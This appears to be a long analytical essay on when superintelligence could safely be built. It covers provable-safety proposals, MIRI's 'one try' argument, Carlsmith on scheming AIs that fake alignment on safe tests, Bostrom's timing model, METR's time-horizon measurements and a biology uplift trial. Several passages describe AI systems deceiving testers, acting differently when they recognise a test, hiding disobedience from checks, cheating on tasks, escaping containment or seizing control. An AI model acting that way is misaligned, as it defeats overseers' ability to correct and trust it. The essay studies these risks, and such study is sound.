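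Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The lowest level for world models is having none. Higher levels include a trained simulator that nobody can inspect and, further up, a model formally proven to be a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. The highest level also uses no world model, because it requires the safety specification to hold in every possible world. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. For the verifier, only the top three of eleven levels give strong guarantees, and all ordinary testing falls below them. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation.

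Critics object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The authors reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that an AI that could carry out a complicated plan to seize control would need accurate expectations about the world, which suggests that accurate models are possible. And because every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, they think it is better to write those assumptions down.

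The last reply is convincing as a defence of the method, but it doesn't help anyone satisfy the release condition. If nobody can write down good enough assumptions, nobody can give the guarantee, and a rule that requires one becomes a permanent ban. The argument from the AI's own abilities is weaker. A machine might have an accurate model that no human can read, and the paper concedes that with something as complex as human behaviour there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability. It suggests that the world model could cover a range of possible human behaviours, with the verifier checking safety for each. That seems sensible, but the wider the range, the harder it will be to prove that a useful system is safe.

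A calculation in their paper shows how much a safety proof depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, then a plan of n steps that is provably safe within the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a plan of a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent, so even a flawless proof could leave people with very little assurance.

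Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that the safety of a world model cannot be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions. Some researchers hope to build checking into the learning process. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out an agenda for systems that refine a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it together, with a measurable error between the two. It cites early results for parts of this agenda, but none for anything close to superintelligence.

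*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) raises another objection, arguing from computer science that no universal procedure can certify the safety of every highly expressive AI without ever making a mistake, missing a safe system or taking impractically long. This would not rule out proving that particular systems are safe. Nobody can write a program that decides whether every other program will eventually stop, but programmers routinely write particular programs that provably do. A rule could refuse permission to any system without a proof of safety, though it would also refuse some safe systems.

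### What machine-checked mathematics changes

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, even simple guarantees about software took a great deal of highly specialised work. They hoped AI would take over much of it, and it has begun to. AI systems now solve hard open problems in mathematics and write proofs that a computer can check. The checker can be a short, simple program, so people don't have to trust the AI that found the proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) points out that the checker is also difficult to cheat, because a proof must cover every case, while an incorrect program can pass a set of tests.

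ARIA, a British government research agency, funds the largest effort described here to put the idea into practice. Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, found that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected. In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose and put more into mathematical tools that those models could use. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections to power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In an earlier American defence programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

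Better provers do little to help with writing the specification. In mathematics, experts usually agree on what a theorem means before anyone proves it. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone first has to define "harmful" and describe enough of the world to tell which advice would turn out badly. A rough approximation may work in ordinary cases but fail when a capable system optimises for it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann explains that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. AI can suggest definitions and look for counterexamples, but people still have to decide whether a definition captures what they care about.

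The proofs are still difficult in the cases that matter most here. Ammann notes that it may be impractical to find a direct proof that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. Her programme is betting on "neural certificates", mathematical objects that an AI learns to produce and that are much easier for a simple checker to confirm than for anyone to find. These could extend guarantees to many more machines, though a grid controller has a far narrower task than a superintelligence.

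The programme has also become less ambitious politically. One of its original aims was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Even the gatekeeper would have controlled deployment rather than construction, because a verifier needs a system, or at least its output, to check. To require a proof before building, regulators would have to demand something earlier, such as a design whose safety follows from how it works, or a proven container in which to train the system before anyone knows what it can do.

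### A theory of minds and goals

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, want people to understand the system itself before anyone builds it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers solve the critical problems of alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that fit human interests. They think this could take decades.

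Advocates of understanding first complain that no one can say with certainty why a current AI model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training, and that no one can adjust its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. These complaints suggest that a mature theory would need to let developers do all three, and that the goal they set would have to stay in place as the system became more capable.

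Requiring a theory of minds is different from requiring a safety proof. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a system that nobody understands, provided the verifier could bound its effects. A theory of minds might show convincingly that a planned system would be dangerous. Developers would then understand the system but still should not build it, so the release condition has to include a safe design as well as an explanation.

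The most natural way to test such a theory is for researchers to predict which goals a training method will produce, then train the model and check. Repeated success on unfamiliar models would be strong evidence for the theory. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where people could not recover from a mistake, so a theory that had passed every test on weaker models might still fail on the first superhuman one. Scher and colleagues could reasonably ask that the theory also explain why its predictions should hold for superhuman models, but it is hard to say in advance what would make that explanation good enough.

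An Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, would govern the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues and would presumably decide when development could resume. They also write that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, currently knows how to align advanced AI with human values. The council would therefore have to find judges who understand the new theory well enough to approve it and who do not simply want the ban to end.

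### Promises about deployment

AI companies have made statements that sound like these conditions. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without a robust way to align and control it. In his debate with Tegmark, Ball said he suspected no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the American government.

Both statements are about release. A company could keep such a promise while training a superintelligence, copying it onto thousands of machines and using it to design its successor, as long as it did not sell access. METR's 2023 proposal closes part of this gap by treating internal use as deployment. It still does not cover the training run, during which a system might deceive its testers or escape, or the stored weights, which someone might steal. The company would also decide for itself whether it had the system under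 control.

OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide thresholds goes further, because it would restrict building as well as selling. But its rule is still tied to capability levels, so a developer could continue to superintelligence one level at a time if its safeguards passed at each. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the developer would also need agreement from scientists outside the company and public support before it began.

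## Why should understanding come before building, and what would waiting cost?

Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think nobody will get that chance with superintelligence, and this is their main reason for wanting understanding first. They make the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Resources for Chapter 10*, they describe the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe. Their argument, drawn together from the book, the website and Yudkowsky's essays, has four premises:

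1. A superhuman system with goals that people did not intend could stop them from correcting it.
2. Methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.
3. The first system able to overpower humanity is therefore the first real test of those methods, and failure may allow no second try.
4. With anything like today's understanding, that test is likely to fail.

If all four are true, people should understand such systems far better before anyone builds one.

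### Could people correct a superhuman system?

NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive software updates by radio, so engineers could fix some faults after it reached Mars. In November 1982, they sent an update for its battery that accidentally overwrote its antenna-pointing software, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses the case to show that a repair mechanism can't fix a fault that disables the repair mechanism. A misaligned AI would also have a reason to cause such a fault, because a correction would stop it from reaching its goal.

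Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a more forgiving approach for early systems with roughly human-level general ability. Developers would give top priority to safeguards for catching and fixing a misaligned model, even if they had not worked out how to align it in the first place. That makes sense while people can still contain the model, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about models that people can't contain.

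Such a model may never exist. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI could ever take over the world, by keeping everyone else powerful enough to stop it. But defending against a superintelligent hacker may require another superintelligent AI, and the attackers and defenders could then overpower humanity if they joined forces. They might not need to coordinate, because a war or disaster could lead many AIs to seize power at about the same time. Carlsmith thinks these situations will be hard to avoid if development continues unabated. So people could lose the ability to correct AI systems as a group even if they could still stop any one of them.

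### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics, had flown earlier probes and had tested this one on the ground, but no ground test had reproduced eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers are much worse off because they understand the inside of their models far less well than NASA understood space. He adds that an intelligent system may notice when its situation has changed and act differently, just as someone who repays a ten-dollar loan might not repay a billion.

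Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warning signs will make up for a lack of understanding. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they discuss OceanGate, whose tourist submarine carried sensors to monitor its hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company kept diving, and the submarine imploded the following June. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the lack of a theory for identifying which readings were dangerous. But OceanGate had also fired a director who warned that monitoring wasn't enough, so the case is at least as much about the company's unwillingness to listen as about the missing theory.

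Their critics reply that capability may rise gradually enough for each generation of AI to help with the next. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to the book, describes how this might work. Developers first train AI agents to do research projects that would take a human expert 12 months, while people can still check that the agents follow instructions. They then ask the agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month projects. Several older agents might together check a new one. No generation would have to align anything vastly smarter than itself, and more labour would be available for checking as the systems improved. Ten thousand copies of an excellent researcher, running at ten times human speed, could do more alignment research in months than the field has done so far.

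The response also quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which they argue that a human-level AI couldn't solve the problem and that one capable of solving it would be too dangerous to trust. The response counters that developers need only many trustworthy one-year researchers. But commenters asked how anyone would know that the research was sound. A program can check whether code runs, but no comparable check shows whether a new training method has made an AI more obedient or just better at hiding its disobedience. If one generation of AI passes an undetected flaw to the next, the flaw may carry over into later checks.

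Gradual progress also doesn't remove the final step from failures that people survive to one that they don't. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI companies to climbers on a dark ladder who earn more at every rung until someone reaches the top and it explodes. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single fatal threshold, but that experience comes only from the steps already taken. Smaller steps do make lessons from one more likely to hold at the next, and slower progress leaves more time to learn them.

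Developers also learn by studying real systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains that he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment on them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right about both periods, a rule that stopped development in 2023 would have given researchers time they could not use well.

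### Is there really only one try?

Yudkowsky argues that developers can have only "one try" at superintelligence even though they will align many models before they reach it, because a large project can allow only one attempt even if its parts allow many. For example, France could lose some battles in 1940 without losing the war. But it had built the Maginot Line, its border fortifications, on the lessons of the previous war, and it had no chance to rebuild after Germany went around them.

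Even so, having a single try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Carlsmith gives the example of a sip from a new bottle of water. If the water contains deadly poison, the drinker won't learn from the mistake, but hardly anyone worries about it. People have also succeeded at difficult things, such as landing on the moon, on the first critical try. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise.

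Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He also thinks the right choices can make the risk very small.

Yudkowsky thinks care can achieve that only where people already know roughly what would work. If someone asked careful aerospace engineers to make a contagious virus that reversed ageing, their methods would lead them to refuse, because science has no good theory of what such a virus would look like. Amodei is surely right that choices affect the risk, but one of the choices he lists is looking inside the model, and developers can do that only as well as the science allows.

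### From safe tests to dangerous situations

In an August 2025 essay on giving AIs safe motivations, Carlsmith describes the two sides' disagreement more exactly. He calls an input "dangerous" if it gives an AI a real chance of successfully going rogue. Developers have to train and test on safe inputs, then rely on the AI to behave well on dangerous ones. If they are wrong, they may not be able to try again. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

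Suppose a company leaves a fake administrator password where a model can find it in a sealed test environment, and the model ignores it in all 10,000 trials. The company now wants to give the model real control of a data centre. The trials would look the same whether the model reliably follows instructions, recognised the test, or follows instructions only when it has little to gain from breaking them.

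Carlsmith breaks the solution into four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and judge accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure it is not faking this behaviour to mislead its developers.
3. Make sure the behaviour carries over to the dangerous inputs it will actually face.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

He expects the instructions to be fairly easy to write, since almost any sensible ones would forbid sabotage or a takeover. Faking seems to him the hardest problem, because a scheming AI tries to act exactly like a safe one. The leap is harder still because people may be unable to judge an AI's more complicated work, and they can't create some situations, such as a world in which someone has already cured cancer. Safe inputs also become scarcer as capability grows. A superintelligence good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

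Carlsmith also gives reasons for optimism. Researchers can test an AI in a huge range of situations at computer speed, change its training and test it again, which no psychologist can do with a person. He thinks people may fairly soon have better reason to trust a roughly human-level AI than a human to turn down a chance to take over. And if researchers can rule out faking, they can study how behaviour changes across similar but harmless shifts without the AI trying to spoil the results.

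So the dispute is about how much carries over from safe inputs to dangerous ones. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks agrees that there will be critical tries, but expects work on weaker AIs to reduce the chance of catastrophe substantially. How much this work helps would depend on how long people have with those AIs, how well they use the time and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks complains that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't settle this, and he has a point. Analogies with space probes show that lessons can fail to carry over, but not how often this will happen with AI. Nobody on the optimistic side has measured it for superhuman systems either.

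### Two ways to be wrong

A rule applied under this uncertainty can fail in two ways. It can let a developer build a system that causes a catastrophe, or it can block a system that would have been safe, so that people lose its benefits for as long as the block lasts. The second failure is hard to detect, because nobody sees how the blocked system would have behaved.

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if developers build now, and p′ the probability if they wait and then build. Let C be the loss from a catastrophe and D the cost of the delay. The expected losses are:

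> building now: pC
>
> waiting: p′C + D

Waiting is better when its expected loss is smaller, so that p′C + D < pC, or:

> (p − p′)C > D

To put numbers into this, start with the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, a figure that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses. That is about 62 million a year. Assume, very generously to the builders, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths at once. Assume also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. For a delay of one year:

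| | Risk now | Risk after a year | Expected lives saved by waiting | Lives lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faster safety progress** | 10% | 8% | 160 million | 62 million | Wait |
| **Slower safety progress** | 10% | 9.5% | 40 million | 62 million | Build |

The risk starts at 10 percent in both rows, but waiting is better in only one because it reduces the risk by different amounts. On these assumptions, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. The answer also depends on whose lives count. If counting future generations made the loss from a catastrophe ten times as large, waiting would be better in both rows.

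D also depends on what the rule forbids. A ban on superintelligence alone would still let people develop weaker AI to improve medicine, so waiting would do less harm than under a halt to all AI development.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom's paper considers only people who are alive today. It assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only choice is between building now and never building, a catastrophe risk of x is worth taking when:

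> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety improves. Let p₀ be the risk at the start and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best waiting time is:

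> t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. This applies the same break-even test to each successive moment. People keep waiting as long as the next bit of risk reduction is worth more than the deaths that occur in the meantime. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
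|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

A long wait makes sense only if safety improves at a moderate rate. If it barely improves, people die during the wait for little gain in safety, and if it improves quickly, the work is soon done and a long wait is unnecessary.

A further version of the model challenges understanding first more directly. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then examine it and use its abilities. He therefore favours moving quickly to the capability and pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But in the model, the risk of an AI catastrophe comes at launch. If the system could deceive its testers or escape while they studied it, the danger would come before the pause, and the case for hurrying to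 that point would be much weaker.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves future generations out of its calculation, and Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of the paper that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. His earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile when future people are counted. The paper's model implies that older people should generally want an earlier launch, but in *Full speed ahead* the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom accepts that people's preferences may differ from their narrow self-interest, for instance because they care about their grandchildren.

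Other models reach less dramatic results. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares a one-off risk from superintelligence with other dangers that build up while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept. Selfish people who valued their own survival would accept a higher risk.

In the economist Charles Jones's 2024 growth model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same chance of extinction every year it runs. The best choice depends strongly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people become richer. If it loses value quickly, there is little reason to risk everyone's life for more of it. But if the AI also lengthens lives, the planner can accept a much larger total risk, because the people risking their lives could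 gain extra years of life as well as wealth.

### Would rivals build it anyway?

All these calculations assume that someone can decide when superintelligence arrives. If one company or country waits, a less careful rival may build it first. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it before democracies do.

The break-even formula can include this. Let k be the chance that a rival builds during the delay, and q the risk of catastrophe if it does. The risk after waiting is then:

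> kq + (1 − k)p′

Take the faster case from the earlier table, where waiting a year cuts the risk from 10 to 8 percent, and suppose a rival's system would carry a risk of 12 percent. If there is an even chance that the rival builds first, the risk after waiting is 10 percent, so the delay achieves nothing. If the chance is only one in ten, the risk is 8.4 percent and waiting still pays. (Anyone who shares Amodei's worry would also have to add the harm from an authoritarian state controlling a system that worked.)

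The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one developer, but Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce a global ban. The AI Futures Project's plan for a delay until 2040 also relies on an agreement, which *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes as a deal between the United States and China that each could verify. Under the plan, both countries would still have extremely fast economic growth, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Yudkowsky and Soares can also reply that if superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, no one gains by building it first.

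Bostrom warns that countries might cheat on an agreement, or that development might move to the least cooperative ones. A leading developer could instead slow down on its own until competitors caught up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. A longer wait would depend on inspectors detecting cheating.

### When a standard becomes a permanent ban

A rule can also fail by requiring something nobody can ever provide. Bostrom fears that a temporary pause could become permanent, especially under a tightly enforced global agreement, because development could not continue anywhere. The people in charge at any given time might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

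Yudkowsky and Soares think the standard could be met. Adler points out in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they do not believe alignment is impossible, and *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) suggested that solving safety could very reasonably take at least 30 years. This answers the charge that they want a permanent ban, though a government might not lift the ban when the time came.

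At the present death rate, and on the same generous assumption about what superintelligence would prevent, a thirty-year delay would lead to about 1.9 billion avoidable deaths. To be worthwhile for people alive today, it would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 23 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is almost certain without the delay, so he could easily accept it. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could not justify the delay for people alive today, even if it removed the danger completely. They would have to appeal to future generations or expect the delay to cause far fewer deaths.

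## How well can tests show what a model can do?

A rule based on capability thresholds works only if developers can find out which thresholds a model has crossed. Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has shown that it can do so, unless it cheated or had already seen the solution. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to elicit it.

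Let C be the best score that anyone could get out of a model on some test, using any prompt, tools or extra training. Testers can try only some of these methods, so:

> best score the testers observed ≤ C

A developer may continue without a stronger safeguard if the model's capability is below the threshold. To know that it is, the developer needs an upper bound on that capability, but the tests give a lower bound.

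The testing method can measurably change a model's results. In January 2026, METR moved its tests to new software and ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new versions (METR, 2026). Without anyone intending it, two of the five did significantly better in the old version, apparently because its prompts and tools suited them.

If the worry is misuse, developers only need to know what realistic attackers could get out of the model, not what every conceivable method could. Testers can also put more effort into this than most attackers can. This reasoning is weaker once the weights are public, because attackers then have years to experiment. It is also weaker for a model that might pursue its own goals, because such a model doesn't need a user to find the right prompt.

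### Questions, agent tasks and human trials

Leading models now beat experts on several sets of biology questions, which are the cheapest tests to run. Researchers call such a set "saturated" when nearly every new model scores close to the top, so the scores no longer distinguish a somewhat useful model from a dangerous one.

Agent tests give the model a computer, some tools and a goal, and a program usually checks the result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. Staff first pick a "scaffold", the program that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it, and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. Then they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and check that it didn't fail just because it reached its text limit. The process takes at least one to two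 weeks.

The third approach, usually called an uplift study, compares novices with and without a model, as in Karnofsky's ideal test, but on tasks that stop short of a real weapon. It tests whether people who know little can ask the right questions and spot a wrong answer, which the other tests don't measure. Some of these studies are done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, recruited 57 novices for written questions and programming tasks. Laboratory trials come closer to the real danger, but they are slow and expensive.

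### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measurement, the "50%-task-completion time horizon". This is the time human experts take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Then it fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

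> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and β are the ones that make the observed results most probable.

Suppose the fit for some model gives h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 82 percent of attempts at one-hour tasks and 30 percent of attempts at 48-hour tasks. The length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time is:

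> h × (1/4)^(1/β) ≈ 1.2 hours

So the same model has a horizon of 12 hours or about one hour, depending on how reliable it has to be. Which figure matters depends on the threat. A low success rate may be enough for a hacker who can retry easily without being noticed, but someone with only one chance needs a higher one.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, as METR (2026) points out. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The 50 percent success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore be completely reliable at a particular task near its horizon, and that task might be dangerous.

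METR calculates error bars by randomly resampling its tasks and attempts many times, refitting the curve each time, and reporting the range that covers 95 percent of the results.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
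| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

(The first four rows predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.)

### Running out of hard tasks

The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of tasks that the models could not do. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that testers place a model's ability between tasks it can solve and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so few were left to set the upper end of its interval. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

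METR's suite had 228 tasks in January 2026, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed humans on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

With so few hard tasks, small decisions can change a model's measured horizon a great deal. In March 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the tasks it had made public, and it fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of those tasks, so the model may just have been good at them. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. That is strictly better than its real record, yet the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model's odd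 failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50 percent success at a longer task length.

Suppose a company sets a threshold at a 40-hour horizon. The intervals for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview include 40 hours, so the test could not have shown whether either model had crossed it. A cautious company could issue a warning when the upper end of the interval reaches 40 hours, but much of the reason for that warning would be the shortage of tasks rather than the model's performance.

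METR's figures are more trustworthy as a trend than as measures of a model's level. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every 131 days from 2023 on. When the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to include uncertainty about the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons changed much more. For instance, they rose by 28 to 47 percent when the attempts at which humans had failed were counted. The trend can help a company decide how often to test, but to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company needs to know the model's level. At 131 days per doubling, the interval for Claude Mythos Preview spans almost a year of progress.

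Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long tasks take humans with how hard they were for 26 AI models. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. The step from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than the step from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

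Limits on hacking tests can similarly make them understate what a model can do. In February 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than the new trend. AISI had also capped how much text each model could process per attempt, and an attacker with a bigger budget could exceed that cap.

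### Does success on a benchmark carry over to real work?

Critics complain that METR's figures exaggerate what models can do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the small and unrepresentative sample of human testers and to the contrived tasks. METR itself had listed many of the ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score METR's tasks, other people or agents rarely interfere, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

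Company data suggest that these differences are large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares projections from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. The real tasks that AI completed with 80 percent success were about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests. The projections were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

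That is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of ordinary office work, but a weaker reason to relax about thresholds. METR's human times are closer to those of a new hire than an expert who knows the project, so the two sets of times don't measure quite the same thing. Researchers who hand over a task in the middle of a busy day also aren't trying to get the model's best performance, which is what a threshold test is meant to measure.

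METR published a new version of its chart in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We can learn something about today's models from those failures, but the results are still only a lower bound on what the models can do. Because a person has to judge each answer by hand, it also takes far longer to find out whether a different approach would have worked.

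Naam also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who estimates 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models on sale. Todd extrapolated this figure from Anthropic's internal index of general ability and did not measure it in a test.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Tests like these can leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, as happened with biology. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests the company could run quickly. It could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

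To resolve this problem, Anthropic supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people handle real cells and chemicals. It did not name the trial. The most likely candidate is the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which appeared six days before Anthropic's statement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund that trial.

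Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks, which together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials and gave no instructions beyond the goals and safety training. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

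The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), and five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at keeping cells alive, with 69 percent succeeding against 55 percent, though a gap of that size could be chance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps as well, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group than the internet group got that far.

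The trial was too small for its main result to show that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed, but the work turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so the models might have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

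The top of that range is the nearest thing this field has to an upper bound. It applies to beginners with four hours of training in using AI, working with mid-2025 models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A more skilled user might have got more out of the AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

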